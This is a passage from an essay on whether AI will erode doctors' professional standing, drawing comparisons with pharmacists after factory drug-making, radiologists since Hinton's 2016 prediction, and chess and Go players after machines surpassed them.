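Women more strongly preferred to do the work themselves, while men leaned towards overseeing AI. Doctors trained in the United States placed more importance on keeping control of analysis, and those trained abroad were more open to focusing on care. The researchers conclude that higher-status groups were drawn to oversight. AI could therefore reinforce the existing hierarchy among doctors if oversight became the new source of prestige, or upset it if people came to recognise connective labour as what humans distinctively add to medicine.

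The first outcome looks more likely, at least for a while, because high-status doctors have more say in how hospitals use AI and which jobs they reward. But oversight earns prestige only if it improves the result. A senior doctor whose corrections make an AI's diagnoses worse might keep that prestige inside the hospital for some years, but would struggle to defend it once patients could see the accuracy figures.

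### What law and professional bodies protect

Licensing laws still give doctors their strongest protection, but some American states have begun to decide which tasks machines may do. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that the system can issue them without a doctor approving each one.

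Illinois reserved therapeutic conversation for humans, which protects therapists more than doctors, since most therapists don't have a medical degree. A pilot in Utah let a machine take over part of prescribing, long one of doctors' main legal powers. Renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets is about the least impressive use of that power, so the pilot hardly threatens doctors' standing yet. The threat would be greater if states let machines write new prescriptions.

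In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the American Medical Association, the main organisation of doctors in the United States, accepts that doctors won't keep every task they do today. It names five lasting responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession.

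Human connection comes first on the framework's list of five responsibilities, but three of the other four amount to being in charge of something. This is close to what Freidson would have predicted, since he thought a profession depends on directing its own work and other people's. The framework gives good reasons for keeping some people who can check the software and take responsibility for it, but is less convincing on why doctors should lead so much of the rest. It says patients will continue to need judgement "that technology alone cannot" provide, but offers no evidence that this will stay true as the technology improves.

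Britain adopted a less restrictive form of legal protection in 1858. Weisz explains that the act let anyone practise medicine but allowed only people on an official register to claim to be licensed. A modern version would let machines diagnose freely but reserve the title of doctor for qualified humans. Patients could tell the two apart and choose between them. Doctors would keep their standing only if patients still saw a reason to go to them.

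Stricter laws require patients to see a doctor whether or not they respect one. Such laws can support doctors' standing indirectly, perhaps for decades, by keeping the title rare, the pay high and the entrance exams hard, all of which impress people. But a patient who sees a doctor only to get a signature has no reason to admire her, and may resent having to pay for the visit.

Legal power sometimes brings honour. A judge's authority comes from the law, and Supreme Court justices ranked above doctors in the early prestige surveys. A notary's stamp also has legal force, but few people look up to notaries for it, probably because a notary mostly confirms signatures, while judges make hard decisions on which other people's lives depend. Even if machines made every diagnosis, doctors who still decided with their patients whether to continue treatment at the end of life might keep a standing like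 a judge's. If they only signed what the software had decided, their standing would be much closer to a notary's.

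## Earlier occupations whose central skill was mechanised

In the 1920s, American pharmacists still made most prescriptions themselves by weighing, grinding and mixing the ingredients. By the 1960s, factories made nearly all medicines, and pharmacists mostly counted tablets and labelled bottles. For decades, a pharmacist's job has been a little like a notary's. A doctor chooses the medicine, a factory makes it, and the law requires a pharmacist to check it and hand it over.

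Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have worked since 2016 under a well-known prediction that AI would soon replace them. Chess and Go players still compete, although no human can beat the best programs. Each case provides evidence of what people in an occupation earned, how others saw them and what they said about their work, though none matches what may happen to doctors.

### Pharmacists after the factories

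Pharmacists still earn a good living, although factories took over their craft of making medicines. The United States now has more than 300,000 pharmacists, far more than in the 1950s, partly because factories supplied new drugs, such as antibiotics, that no pharmacist could have made by hand. The median pharmacist earned about $137,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is well above a registered nurse's pay but far below a doctor's. Licensing also helped pharmacists, because the law requires one to supervise dispensing.

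Pharmacists' professional standing was shakier. *Incomplete professionalization* (Denzin, 2008; first published in 1968 with Curtis Mettlin as co-author) used pharmacy as its example of an occupation that had only partly become a profession. In a lecture for the Harvey Whitney Award (1976), an American pharmacy prize, the winner listed names that social scientists had given the field, including "marginal profession", "quasiprofession" and "peripheral profession", and added that even many of pharmacy's own intellectuals found it hard to call pharmacists professionals. The names reflected a real weakness in pharmacists' position, since they controlled little besides the sale. Doctors decided which drug a patient got, and manufacturers knew how to make it.

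Pharmacists responded by looking for a new skill. Birenbaum (1982), in *Reprofessionalization in pharmacy*, describes how they created professional organisations, set high standards of training and took on clinical responsibility after changes in technology and financing threatened their old role. Clinical pharmacy, in which pharmacists concentrate on how a patient uses drugs rather than on the drugs themselves, began in the mid-1960s. *History of clinical pharmacy and clinical pharmacology* (1981) traces it partly to dissatisfaction with the old way of working. According to *The Origins of the Clinical Pharmacy Program* (Day, Goyan and colleagues, 1991), the University of California, San Francisco helped pioneer it.

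*Clinical Pharmacy in the 1980s* (Smith, 1982) lists the new tasks of hospital pharmacists: interviewing patients about the drugs they had taken, joining ward rounds, monitoring treatment, reporting bad reactions, answering questions about drugs and counselling patients going home.

Talking to patients about their medicines was a new role that pharmacists had to win, rather than an old part of the job that they had more time for once factories did the rest. Under the American Pharmaceutical Association's 1952 code of ethics, pharmacists were supposed to send questions about a prescription's effects to the doctor rather than discuss them with the patient. Even in 1982, Smith was still asking whether the new role would survive the decade, though he thought it would.

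Pharmacists who moved from the hospital dispensary to the ward seem to have liked the change. *The Evolution and Metamorphosis of the Pharmacy Practice Model*, a Harvey Whitney Award lecture, recalls that their relations with doctors and nurses became more personal and respectful. Prize-winners are likely to have had better experiences than most, though, and many pharmacists stayed behind the counter. Registered pharmacists surveyed in Oklahoma were significantly less satisfied with their profession than with their jobs, possibly because the pay and conditions were decent but the work used less of their training than they had hoped. More recent complaints have been about time. In the autumn of 2023, staff at some CVS and Walgreens pharmacies walked out, saying there were too few of them to fill prescriptions and give vaccinations safely.

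The public doesn't seem to hold the loss of their craft against pharmacists. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 57% of Americans rated pharmacists' honesty and ethics as high or very high, slightly more than gave doctors those ratings. The poll measures trust rather than prestige, but it suggests that people can go on trusting an occupation after machines have taken over the work it was known for.

Pharmacy resembles medicine more closely than most mechanised trades do. Pharmacists need a licence, they serve sick people, and their customers mainly want the result. Hardly anyone insisted on handmade pills once factories could make tablets more cheaply and consistently, which suggests that patients may not insist on human diagnoses either.

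Pharmacists also had an option that doctors may lack. They moved from making drugs to advising on them, which no machine could do well for decades. A doctor who loses diagnosis to AI would find a similar move harder, because the same software can also explain drugs to the patient. Even among pharmacists, only some made the move. Some ended up advising doctors on hospital wards, while others with similar training checked tablets in chain stores. Doctors could divide in the same way, into those who spend their days with very ill patients and those who mostly sign off on the software's output.

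### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outdo them within five years, or ten at most. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls finding the prediction compelling but the advice less obvious after looking into what radiologists do.

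Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Britain is short of 2,300 radiologists, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

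Radiologists' pay has risen too. Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* reports that only orthopaedic specialists and cardiologists earned more. The figure is rough because it comes from a survey that included only about 177 radiologists. A much larger survey of doctors put the year's rise at 6.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

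This happened while AI was spreading. About half of American radiologists now use it in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments used it in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. But the Royal College of Radiologists found that AI was not yet reducing radiologists' workload overall. It helped most often with drafting reports, but only 24% of the departments that used it for this said it reduced their workload.

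High pay and fierce competition for training posts suggest that radiologists have kept their standing within medicine. Their standing with the public is harder to judge, since most patients never meet the person who reads their scan.

A radiologist writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other work because of forecasts like Hinton's. If many others did the same, his prediction may have helped to raise radiologists' pay by reducing their number. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI.

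### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hospitals order more scans when scans become quicker. In the early 2000s they replaced film with digital images, and radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Mousa writes that no radiologist lost a job. Across the United States, the amount of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

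Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar tasks.

If AI halved the time it takes to read a scan and everything else took as long as before, work that used to take 100 minutes would take 82, so the same radiologists could handle 22% more scans. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would more than use up the saving. If AI did all the reading, the same work would take 64 minutes, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had risen by 56%.

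The result is very different for a radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of her time reading scans. If AI did all the reading, she would have a tenth of her work left, and the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to keep her as busy as before. A consultant quoted by Stempniak says there is now a lot of remote radiology work, so the 2012 figure may make the profession look safer than it is.

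Another reason is that the software often does worse in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Older software for reading mammograms was a costly disappointment. Medicare paid American radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms. But in a large study, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

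Newer systems can write a whole report instead of looking for one disease, but the quality of the reports varies. When a researcher compared four AI models on chest X-rays, the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) describes radiology practices that already use report-drafting models in research studies, before the Food and Drug Administration has authorised them. I expect poor accuracy to be among the first of these obstacles to disappear.

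Rules and insurance may last longer. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Medicare is also reluctant to pay extra for software that looks for lung nodules, partly because existing fees may already cover that work, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026). Mousa adds that regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and that malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it because they worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

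Some hospital managers say that regulation is now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Katz would have AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital group, said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

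That is less impressive than it sounds, because few women at a routine screening have cancer. If 50 in every 10,000 do (a typical figure), a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 50 times. Three errors is still very good, but hospitals would also need to know how many healthy women the AI flags.

Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The union Doctors Council (2026) called on the hospitals to "value healers over algorithms". Neither side is neutral, since Katz wants to save money and the doctors want to protect their jobs. But in the reported discussion, neither Katz nor the other managers raised the possibility that patients would insist on a human reader.

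Most of the reasons for keeping radiologists have nothing to do with a preference for humans.

| Why hospitals still need radiologists | Does it depend on patients wanting a human? |
|---|---|
| Demand for scans keeps growing | No |
| The job includes other tasks | Partly, when radiologists talk to patients |
| Software does worse in hospitals than in tests | No |
| Insurers and regulators require a doctor | Not directly, though voters may like such rules |
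| Malpractice insurers won't cover software alone | No |

Radiology is therefore good evidence that a job can outlast a confident prediction of its end, but poor evidence that patients will pay for a human once a machine is better. Unlike pharmacists, who lost their central skill, radiologists have so far kept most of their job, including most of the reading of scans.

Patients know their family doctor, which gives her a protection that most radiologists lack. But she has fewer of the other protections if software can take a history and suggest a diagnosis without her. Demand for her time may also grow less than demand for scans did, since a visit can take up a patient's whole morning and a scan takes only a few minutes.

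### What radiologists say about the work

Radiologists who like AI mostly describe tools that help them without taking over. In *This job has become the ultimate case study*, Shadpour Demehri told CNN that AI "just makes our job more efficient and more meaningful". Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that growing caseloads and falling fees leave radiologists badly burnt out. Chang later founded a company whose software writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports and saves them nearly an hour a shift, so he has a reason to see AI as the solution.

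Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez about another thing AI can't do: "A computer can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying." But Reincke is an interventional radiologist, so she uses imaging to guide procedures on patients. Her colleagues who read scans at home aren't with patients to comfort them.

Radiologists' work may become less pleasant as the software improves. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, expects radiologists to spend their time judging AI decisions that are nearly all correct and looking for the rare mistake, according to Knowable Magazine. Another radiologist, Paul Yi, says this will take "a whole mental rewiring". It sounds much like the radiotherapy planners' fear of becoming "button-pushers". Such checking is also hard to do well. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who had computer prompts found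 barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear.

Checking a machine's output also requires skills that trainees used to learn by doing routine work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. The same problem could affect the technologists who take the images. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, thinks AI may be removing the way into such jobs, even though the San Francisco area has about 600 fewer technologists than its size would suggest.

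### Chess and Go

Chess players completely lost their lead over machines. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Kasparov later recalled wondering whether people would still play chess once that happened.

For a while, humans seemed to have a role as partners to chess programs. Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a centaur tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more closely. People who expected humans and machines to work together in other jobs often cited centaur chess as an example.

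The partnership between human players and chess programs didn't last. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a day by playing against itself, then played 100 games against the best existing program without losing one. A human partner now probably adds nothing to a top program, and may weaken its play by overruling a good move.

Many doctors hope to keep diagnosing by correcting the machine's mistakes. The history of centaur chess suggests, worryingly, that this may work for some years and then stop. Doctors' corrections could stay useful for longer, because a doctor can examine a patient or notice a fact that nobody typed in, while the human and computer in a chess team see the same board. But that advantage would shrink as machines got access to more of this information.

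Ordinary chess between humans still thrived. At the end of 2022, the New York Times wrote that the game had not been so popular since the world championship of 1972. Much of the new interest came from the pandemic, online play and a hit television series about a fictional champion rather than from chess programs, though these do help people practise and let spectators see who is winning.

Popularity has not made most chess professionals rich. The prize fund for the 2024 world championship match was $2.5 million, less than the $3 million offered in 1990, even before adjusting for inflation. Some players now earn more from teaching or streaming than from tournaments. Their standing with fans doesn't seem to have suffered, because fans compare them with other people rather than with computers.

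Medicine can't copy this success. Chess tournaments ban computer help as cheating, which protects the human effort that spectators pay to watch. Patients pay to get well, and a similar ban in a hospital would make that harder.

Go has survived as a game, but one of its best players lost heart. Lee Sedol, whose defeat by AlphaGo led philosophers to write about the achievement gap, explained his retirement to the Yonhap news agency in 2019 by saying that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He lost his farewell match 2–1 to a Korean program, even though he started two of the games with a two-stone advantage. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for leaving.

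Lee's stated reason does not apply well to most doctors. He had spent his life trying to be the best in the world, which few family doctors ever hoped to be. They have more reason to fear that they will no longer be useful to their patients.

Younger players have coped better. Shin Jin-seo, who was a teenager when AlphaGo beat Lee, studied intensively with AI and became the world's top-ranked player. Fans gave him a nickname combining his name with "artificial intelligence" because his moves so often match the computer's. A medical student who grows up with diagnostic AI might feel just as comfortable with it. But unlike Shin, she would have no opponents to beat and no audience that wanted her to work without help.
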